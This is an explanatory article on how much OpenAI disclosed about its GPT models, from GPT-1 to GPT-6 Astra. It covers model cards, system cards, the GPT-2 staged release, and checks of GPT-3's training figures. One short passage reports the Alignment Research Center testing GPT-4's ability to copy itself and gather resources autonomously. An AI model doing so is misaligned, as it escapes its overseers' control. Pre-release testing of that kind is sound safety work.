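# Transparency of OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-6: what is disclosed and what is withheld

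## What there is to disclose about a language model

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Since 2018 it has developed the GPT series of language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict text. Once trained, they can answer questions, write programs or carry out tasks. OpenAI has published some account of the model with each major release, but what these accounts contain has changed a great deal. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has a table of the five datasets used to train the model, with the size of each and its share of the mix. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has one sentence describing the model's training data, which says that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.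 Most of the rest of the card covers safety tests and safeguards.

OpenAI published a little more about Astra's data in a form associated with the European Union's AI Act. The seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read text) and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one source. The form doesn't show how much of the training text was books, computer code or conversations with ChatGPT.

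### From raw data to later updates

Work on a model starts with gathering data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a Stanford-led project that scores AI developers on 100 disclosure questions. Wan, Klyman and colleagues separate public data, licensed data, data from users, material that people write for the purpose, and synthetic data that other models generate. For each kind they ask for the top five sources, and then for details such as what the developer paid for licences or what instructions it gave its data workers. Writers, artists and programmers can hardly object or ask for payment unless they know that their work is in the data. Regulators need much the same information to check compliance with privacy and copyright law. Researchers use it to trace a model's biases to their source, and a rival could use it to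 find data for its own models.

Developers then discard most of the raw text. OpenAI cut GPT-3's Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, so the filtering rules mattered a good deal. A developer can publish those rules, the software that applies them, and the kinds of text they remove. This mostly helps researchers, who want to know whether a quality filter also removes a dialect or a subject, and website owners who asked crawlers to stay away.

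Architecture is the design of the network: its type, number of layers, width and total size. Developers measure size in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and call the files that hold them weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Researchers can use such figures to study how ability grows with size, and customers can use them to guess at running costs. Rivals probably gain the most, because they can avoid failed experiments by starting from a design that works.

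In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from the whole body of data. The central figure here is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, which researchers measure in FLOP. For a network that uses all its parameters on every token, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers (parameters, tokens and total FLOP) can estimate the third, so a developer that wants to keep one secret must also withhold a second.

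Hardware figures are less informative. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors used for training) at a site in Texas. Nobody can calculate the training compute from that number without also knowing the type of chip, how long the chips ran and the share of that time they spent on useful work. Regulators could use compute to decide which models need closer oversight, and environmental researchers want to know how much energy the training used.

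Post-training is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before an answer. A developer could disclose who the raters were, what they were paid, what behaviour the training rewarded, and whether it used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It could also publish the rules for behaviour that it trains its models towards, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Users and business customers would then have some way to tell whether an odd refusal was intended.

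A developer can also disclose how it tested a model and what the results were. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results. They want every score tied to a named benchmark, a metric and the prompts, because a general-purpose model's score can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. Readers also need to know whether the test questions were in the training data. Brown and colleagues admitted that a filtering bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, which at least let readers discount the affected scores. Wan and colleagues found no company in 2025 that disclosed this overlap adequately. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, published rules that also set the safeguards for each rating. It is harder to decide how much to disclose about these tests, because regulators and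 safety researchers have good reason to want the full results, but those results could also help someone looking for a safeguard that fails.

At release, the developer decides who may use the model and on what terms, how to monitor use, and how long to keep what users type. Customers need to know most of this before they sign a contract. It is harder to learn what happens after release. Wan and colleagues rank usage data and the models' effects on the economy among the most opaque subjects, alongside training data and compute.

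A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Businesses that built on the old version need notice, and researchers need version numbers so that others can repeat their experiments. Companies also revise the documents they publish about a model. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI recorded in the Astra card's change log that it had corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. Later versions may come with no new account of their training data, because OpenAI stated in the European form that its disclosures cover Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

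This information can be useful without being public. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* marks whether each item is intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build the model into their own products. Regulators can therefore learn things that rivals, authors and independent researchers do not.

### Documentation, access and verification

People use "openness" to mean documentation, access or verification, and a developer can provide any one of these without the others.

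When the first demonstrations of GPT-3 were circulating, people without an invitation could read how OpenAI had built the model but could not try it. OpenAI had published the architecture and a table of the training data but kept the weights. It offered access through an API, a paid connection that lets outsiders send text to a model on the company's servers without receiving its weights. *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API* described the API as still invite-only at that time.

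DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all offered open-weight models, which anyone can download, run, probe and modify, yet the three companies averaged only 30 out of 100 in the 2025 index. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81, so the other three could have disclosed more and chose not to. The weights do not make up for the missing documents, because they contain no list of the texts used to train the model.

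Verification means that outsiders check a claim for themselves. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that it was "probably not yet capable of autonomously doing so". The public had no access to GPT-4 at that point, and OpenAI never published its size or the make-up of its training data. The check was useful, but it covered only one behaviour and could not have confirmed a statement about where the data came from.

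Readers have to take documentation on trust if nobody verifies it, and it can mislead them even when every sentence is true. *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases partial details about how it handles personal data, giving people a false sense of security.

### Datasheets and model cards

Today's documents descend largely from two proposals of 2018. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, started from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet on its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wanted the same for every dataset, and wrote questions in seven groups:

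- **Motivation:** why the dataset exists, who created it and who funded it.
- **Composition:** what the items are and how many; whether they are a sample of something larger; errors; confidential, offensive or sensitive material; whether a reader could identify individuals.
- **Collection process:** how, when and by whom; the collectors' pay; ethical review; notice to the people concerned, their consent, and any way to revoke it.
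- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** the steps, and whether the raw data and the software are still available.
- **Uses:** past uses, other possible ones, and tasks to avoid.
- **Distribution:** who receives the dataset, how, and under what licence or legal restriction.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, how to reach them, corrections, updates, limits on retention and the fate of old versions.

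Gebru and colleagues revised the questions while testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical matters in an early draft, so the researchers spread those questions among the others. On advice from outside lawyers, they replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with questions about relevant facts. They conceded that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information, and stated that it does not prove what a dataset contains.

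Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, turned from the data to the trained model. They had in mind a record of one or two pages, and their main worry was a model that works well on average and badly for some group, as commercial face recognition had for darker-skinned women. A model card has nine sections:

- **Model details:** developer, date, version, type, training methods, licence and a contact address.
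- **Intended use:** main uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope.
- **Factors:** the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance may vary.
- **Metrics:** the measures, the decision thresholds and the treatment of uncertainty.
- **Evaluation data:** the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any preprocessing.
- **Training data:** the same information where possible.
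- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as age with gender.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, risks, mitigations and uses of particular concern.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** whatever remains, including further tests that someone should run.

"Where possible" is a large exception. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the model details should not require anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that training data might be proprietary too. In one of their two sample cards, for a program that detects toxic comments, the training data entry begins with the word "Proprietary" and then briefly describes the sources. A sparse entry on data is therefore consistent with the format. But they also wrote that a developer should at least describe how the data is distributed across the relevant groups or factors, which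 OpenAI's sentence on Astra does not do.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the other weakness, that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, so they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. The format still spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) drew on 32,000 model cards. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that people harmed by a model might use its card to seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

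### Technical reports, model cards and system cards

A technical report is a company's own paper on how it built a model and how the model performs. It has no set format, so the company can describe the model's architecture and training data at length or leave both out. A model card is shorter and follows a template. OpenAI published both a paper and a model card for GPT-2 and for GPT-3.

The system card came from Meta, where Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed it in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* as an overview of a system's parts, how they interact and how the system uses data. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that a product usually combines several models with other software, and that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and recommend pictures in another. A card for the classifier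 alone would not show how each product uses it. Meta's pilot covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed and was meant to explain to users, experts or not, why they see particular posts.

OpenAI adopted the system card's name and wide scope, but used them to report on risk. In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, it credited both earlier kinds of card and explained that its analysis often covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. The card describes what GPT-4 might do wrong and what OpenAI had done about it. This fills a gap, since the model card has no dedicated place for safety tests, as Dhar and colleagues point out. But a document can cover a product's risks thoroughly and contain almost nothing about how the model was made.

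OpenAI now uses the names "model card" and "system card", and "addendum" for updates. On its *Deployment safety* page, a model card covers a single image classifier, a system card covers the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6, and an addendum to Astra's card covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

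## GPT-1 and GPT-2, 2018–2019: full papers and a delayed release of the weights

OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, now called GPT-1, in 2018 with an ordinary research paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues. The model is a 12-layer transformer (the network design that supplies the T in GPT) with a width of 768, meaning that it represents each token with 768 numbers. The researchers trained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, and then trained it a little further for each test task. The paper gives the learning rate and its schedule, the amount of text in each training step, and the number of passes through the books (100). GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. The paper also reports a task where it scored 56%, below an older system's 61.7%.

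These details are enough for a rough estimate of the training compute. Radford and colleagues likened the size of BooksCorpus to that of a billion-word benchmark, so 100 passes over it is roughly 10¹¹ tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training GPT-1's approximately 117 million parameters took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 1/4,500 of the figure for GPT-3.

A year later, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) kept most of this design and trained it at four sizes. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* lists their changes to the design. It uses the name GPT-2 for only the largest model, but the name soon came to cover all four.

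| Layers | Width | Parameters in the paper | OpenAI's later count | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million | 14 February 2019 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million | May 2019 |
| 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 774 million | August 2019 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 5 November 2019 |

The two sets of counts refer to the same models, and a reader can work out from the paper which set is right. For a transformer of this type:

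parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² + (vocabulary + context length) × width

The first term covers the layers, and the second covers the tables that turn each token and its position in the text into numbers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context length (the most text it can take in at once) of 1,024 tokens, which gives about 1,557 million parameters for the largest model and supports the later count. Using GPT-1's smaller vocabulary of about 40,000 instead gives 1,540 million, so OpenAI probably forgot to update the vocabulary in its first calculation. Outsiders could find this trivial error only because OpenAI had published the architecture.

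### How OpenAI built WebText

Radford and colleagues built a new dataset, WebText, to train GPT-2. They wanted text on as many subjects as possible but found too many unintelligible pages in Common Crawl. Instead, they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to select pages. They collected every outbound link that had received at least 3 karma (Reddit's measure of votes), 45 million links in all. Their paper identifies the two programs they used to extract the text. They then removed duplicates, pages in languages other than English, and links created after December 2017, as well as all Wikipedia pages, because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia. The final dataset contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

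The paper reports flaws in this process. GPT-2 translated French into English better than a model trained only on English should have, so the researchers searched the data and found 10 megabytes of French that their filter had missed. They also checked how much of GPT-2's test data appeared in its training data, WebText. For common language-modelling benchmarks, an average of 3.2% of the eight-token sequences in the test data also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the benchmarks' own training data. About 15% of the news articles in one reading test were in WebText, and Radford and colleagues estimated that this accounted for between half a point and one point of GPT-2's score of 55.

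The GPT-2 paper describes training in less detail than the GPT-1 paper did. Radford and colleagues wrote that they had tuned the learning rate by hand for each model, but gave no values. They mentioned "heuristic based cleaning" of the data without listing the rules. Each training step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps, so readers can't calculate the compute as they can for GPT-1. It also omits the hardware and cost. OpenAI also withheld WebText, the original training code and, at first, the weights of the three larger models.

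### The staged release

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on 14 February 2019, together with the smallest model and code for generating text from it. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the rest because it feared misuse. It thought people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that everyone else would have time to discuss the consequences.

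OpenAI published no timetable in February and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it began to speak of "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. That month it released the 345-million-parameter model, arguing that this model wrote coherent text less easily than the full one and that many groups could already train something similar. It gave the two larger models to selected partners. It also published a subset of WebText and a large collection of GPT-2's outputs, so that researchers could work on detecting machine-written text.

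In August OpenAI released the next model, with 774 million parameters, and named four research partners. Cornell University was studying whether readers believed GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2, and the University of Oregon was testing for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether GPT-2's text could still be detected after the model was trained further on a specialised subject. OpenAI shared models under a non-commercial legal agreement, which it published for other organisations to reuse.

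*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a technical report that OpenAI issued at the same time, describes what the company had learned before it released the full model. OpenAI staff monitored public forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but found no direct misuse. Most of these people showed little understanding of machine learning.

In the Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles the readers saw, to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the 72% measures what a propagandist could do with GPT-2's help. The model's unselected output would probably have seemed credible to fewer readers.

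Detection worked less well on text from larger models. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time about text from the smallest model and 74% of the time about text from the largest. Better methods reached the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If, for example, one post in a hundred were machine-written and a detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495 that people had written.

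OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. According to OpenAI, the Cornell team had found that readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the model already available. The Middlebury researchers had shown that they could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but that it couldn't be aware of every threat. It is unclear whether the delay prevented some misuse or there was little to prevent.

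OpenAI released a model card with the full model, using the format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. The card drew on tests OpenAI's staff had run for gender, racial and religious bias in GPT-2, which they warned were not comprehensive. At this stage, the card supplemented a detailed paper rather than replacing one.

### Objections, and what outsiders rebuilt

Critics responded to the February announcement almost at once. The next day, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for releasing the model because that side had received little thoughtful attention. It left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

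The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without evidence. I think this criticism fairly describes the announcement, which listed possible misuses but reported no experiments on any of them. OpenAI had also picked the sample texts by hand, and it said that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects. The partner studies did supply some evidence for withholding the model, but six months or more after OpenAI had decided to do so.

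Until November, outsiders also could not use the public models to reproduce the results that had made GPT-2 famous, because those results came from the largest model, which was still withheld. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for a full release. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same online magazine, defended the decision to withhold it. The article rejected a popular comparison with Photoshop, according to which society could cope with faked text because it had coped with faked photographs. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

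Others suspected a publicity stunt. The press had adopted the phrase "too dangerous to release", and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) was still using it in November. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed the accusation of hype but also described shock at the quality of GPT-2's writing. The decision brought OpenAI attention, but that doesn't establish that attention was the motive.

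OpenAI replied that it was testing a norm. It had called the decision an experiment from the start, admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers have long debated what to publish. By November other developers had released larger models, so holding back GPT-2 could no longer achieve much. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The example had some influence. In 2019, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, and AI21 Labs all held back larger versions of their own models.

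Others rebuilt the model even though OpenAI withheld the weights. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of the groups had yet released a full-size model. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released one. They followed the paper's rule for collecting Reddit links to build OpenWebText, a substitute for WebText, and adapted another group's public code. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

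The paper therefore gave capable outsiders most of what they needed to build a similar model, even without the data, code or learning rates. It was less useful for studying the original. For example, researchers could not tell from OpenWebText whether a particular article was in WebText, or which pages OpenAI's cleaning rules had removed.

### Early statements about publishing less

The February announcement also quoted a warning from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which sets out its principles. In the Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. The passage was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. It doesn't mention competition, which OpenAI later gave as a reason for withholding details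 of GPT-4.

OpenAI's founders had privately discussed withholding research years before GPT-2. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind emailed Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Hassabis argued that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post that made a similar case. Ilya Sutskever, another founder and later a co-author of both GPT papers, replied to Musk about the post. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, he argued. He added that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science",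 to which Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange on 5 March 2024, after Musk had sued it. The main text of its post leaves out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Simon Willison quoted the full version the next day, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reprinted it from the court record. So at least one founder saw early openness partly as a way to attract researchers, and expected it to end.

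Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to open-source its language models, among other things (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI denied that any formal founding agreement existed. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It did not rule on their merits.

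## GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020–2022: detailed papers, access only through OpenAI's servers

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, six months after releasing the last of GPT-2's weights. The paper describes training in more detail than the GPT-2 paper had, including the learning rates and the amount of training, which OpenAI left out in 2019. OpenAI has never released GPT-3's weights. *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models, still listed them as closed in 2026.

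Brown and colleagues trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, and used the name GPT-3 mainly for the largest. The design is almost the same as GPT-2's, except that alternate layers restrict which earlier tokens the model can draw on.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens per training step | Learning rate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.25 × 10²⁰ |
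| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.41 × 10²⁰ |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.37 × 10²¹ |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.38 × 10²¹ |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.77 × 10²¹ |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.20 × 10²² |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.31 × 10²² |
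| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.14 × 10²³ |

The GPT-3 paper's appendices add the optimiser's settings and the learning rate schedule, which rose over the first 375 million tokens and then fell to a tenth of its peak by 260 billion. Brown and colleagues said they trained on V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft, but didn't say how many chips they used or how long the training took.

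### Checking the published numbers

The GPT-3 paper gives enough detail for a reader to check some of its figures against others. The approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the paper reports 3.14 × 10²³. The small difference comes from rounding, because Brown and colleagues used a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. The formula that worked for GPT-2 gives the same count for 96 layers, a width of 12,288, a context length of 2,048 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary.

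The agreement on compute is weaker evidence than it looks because Brown and colleagues used the same approximation. They ignored the attention operation, in which the model relates tokens to one another. They thought it usually took less than 10% of the total compute, so the true figure may be a few per cent higher. An independent check would need the missing hardware figures.

The second-largest model's listed width of 5,140 is probably a misprint for 5,120. Under the parameter formula, a width of 5,140 would give 12.95 billion parameters, while 5,120 gives 12.85 billion, the figure in an appendix. A width of 5,120 also fits the paper's statement that each layer has 40 attention heads of 128 numbers each.

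The table of training data allows a similar check. Brown and colleagues didn't use the five datasets in proportion to their size. They drew more often on the ones they considered better, so the model went through some of them several times and saw less than half of others. Each full pass through a dataset is an epoch:

epochs = share of training × 300 billion ÷ tokens in the dataset

| Dataset | Tokens | Share of training | Epochs in the paper | Epochs recalculated |
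|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 3.47 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The figures for Common Crawl, Books1 and Books2 agree with the paper apart from rounding. Rounding can also explain the difference for Wikipedia, since "3 billion" and "3%" could each be off by a sixth. It can't explain the difference for WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset, because the result is at least 3.3 epochs however the figures were rounded, and the paper gives 2.9. The figures would fit if WebText2 held about 23 billion tokens, or if its share were about 18%, but the table alone doesn't show which number is wrong. The error matters little for most purposes, but an estimate of how often GPT-3 saw a particular web page,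 which affects how likely it was to memorise the page, could be off by a fifth.

Brown and colleagues even published the rule that decided which Common Crawl pages to keep. They trained a simple classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from raw Common Crawl, and it gave each page a score between 0 and 1. They then kept pages partly at random, and the formula in the paper implies:

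chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. A page with a score of 0.5 had a 2.6% chance of being kept, and a page with a score of 0 had a chance of about 1 in 500. Reddit users had chosen the links in WebText, so their tastes also influenced which pages from the rest of the web went into GPT-3's training data. Researchers can study that effect because they know the filtering rule.

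### Test questions in the training data

The paper also describes at length a filtering bug that left test questions in GPT-3's training data. Before training, Brown and colleagues searched the data for any sequence of 13 words that also appeared in their test questions, and tried to remove the matching passages. The bug made the search fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they found it, retraining the model would have cost too much.

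OpenAI's researchers measured how overlap with the training data affected GPT-3's test scores. For each test, they removed every question that overlapped and scored the model again on the rest. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this removed 29% of the questions and lowered the score from 82.3% to 79.3%. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they found 132 of the 273 problems in the training data, and the score fell from 88.6% to 86.2%. They marked both results with an asterisk. They also dropped five language-modelling tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

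Most other scores barely changed. Brown and colleagues warned that this wasn't conclusive, because the remaining questions might be easier, which would hide the benefit the model got from having seen the others. They thought this was unlikely to have happened across so many tests.

### The two unidentified book datasets

Books1 and Books2 are the main gap in the GPT-3 paper's account of its training data. The paper describes them only as "two internet-based books corpora". Together they held 67 billion tokens and supplied 16% of the text used in training. OpenAI had named the book collection it used for GPT-1, but writers couldn't tell from the GPT-3 paper whether their books were in either dataset. Both datasets have since come up in authors' copyright lawsuits against OpenAI.

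### The move to an API

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the paper, OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of customers. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models:

- Selling access would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large that few organisations could run them, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses.
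- OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

The second reason is a good argument for offering an API, but not for withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have offered an API and released the weights too. The other two do depend on keeping the weights private, because people who had them could avoid paying OpenAI, and OpenAI couldn't supervise what they did. Years later, in a comment to a US government agency on open-weight models, OpenAI recounted the decision and quoted the arguments about money and misuse.

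OpenAI used the API to control who could use its models and how. Before launching an application, customers had to pass a review covering who its users were and how freely those users could generate text. OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or faked grassroots campaigns. In September 2020, it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020).

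Outside researchers had less access to GPT-3 than to GPT-2, which anyone could download and examine from November 2019. To study GPT-3, they had to apply to an academic access programme. By September 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with "a very limited number".

None of the three reasons justified publishing less about how OpenAI made its models. But the API made papers a less reliable guide to the product. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a copy that won't change, whereas an API customer depends on the company to explain what is running on its servers. In its announcement, OpenAI described the API models as having weights from the GPT-3 family and said that it was constantly upgrading its technology.

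OpenAI named the four main API models Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci but didn't state their sizes. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, estimated the sizes by running tests from the GPT-3 paper on the API models and comparing the scores. This was possible only because the paper had reported scores for all eight of its model sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, Curie scored 68.5%, while the paper's 6.7-billion-parameter model had scored 67.4% and the next larger one 70.9%. Across several tests, the scores of the four API models were close to those of the paper's models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively. EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive rather than ironclad.

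### Codex: a paper about a different version

Codex is a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described it about as thoroughly as Brown and colleagues had described GPT-3. In May 2020 they collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. They listed the rules that reduced this to 159 gigabytes, such as removing files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters. The largest model had 12 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. This training took about 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the compute for the GPT model they started from.

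Chen and colleagues also released their test, HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt.

The Codex paper covers "several early Codex models" rather than the ones customers used. According to its abstract, a "distinct production version" ran GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. The paper describes the commercial models only as descendants of the early ones.

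*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) compared Codex with open models to measure how well each predicted code it had never seen. The researchers could use Codex only through the API, under the name code-davinci-001, and didn't know what data that version had been trained on, so they couldn't rule out that it had already seen the test code.

### InstructGPT and its labellers

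In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a group of GPT-3 versions trained to follow instructions. The paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), followed in March and described three stages of post-training for models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. First, human labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers. Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted InstructGPT so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

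The paper gives the number of training prompts at each stage and where they came from:

| Stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | none | 31,144 |

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified users that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues didn't use prompts from customers' finished products, removed personal information, and took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer. The paper shows invented examples instead of real customer prompts.

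OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, but the paper doesn't give the amount.

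These details matter because the researchers trained the model to follow the labellers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method matched GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and OpenAI's researchers, and not to any broader "human values". They also disclosed that they had changed the labellers' priorities partway through the project, from putting helpfulness to the user first in the training data to putting truthfulness and avoiding harm first in the final evaluation. This disclosure lets readers see that the researchers tested InstructGPT against a stricter standard than the one they had trained it on.

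### Which model was on the API?

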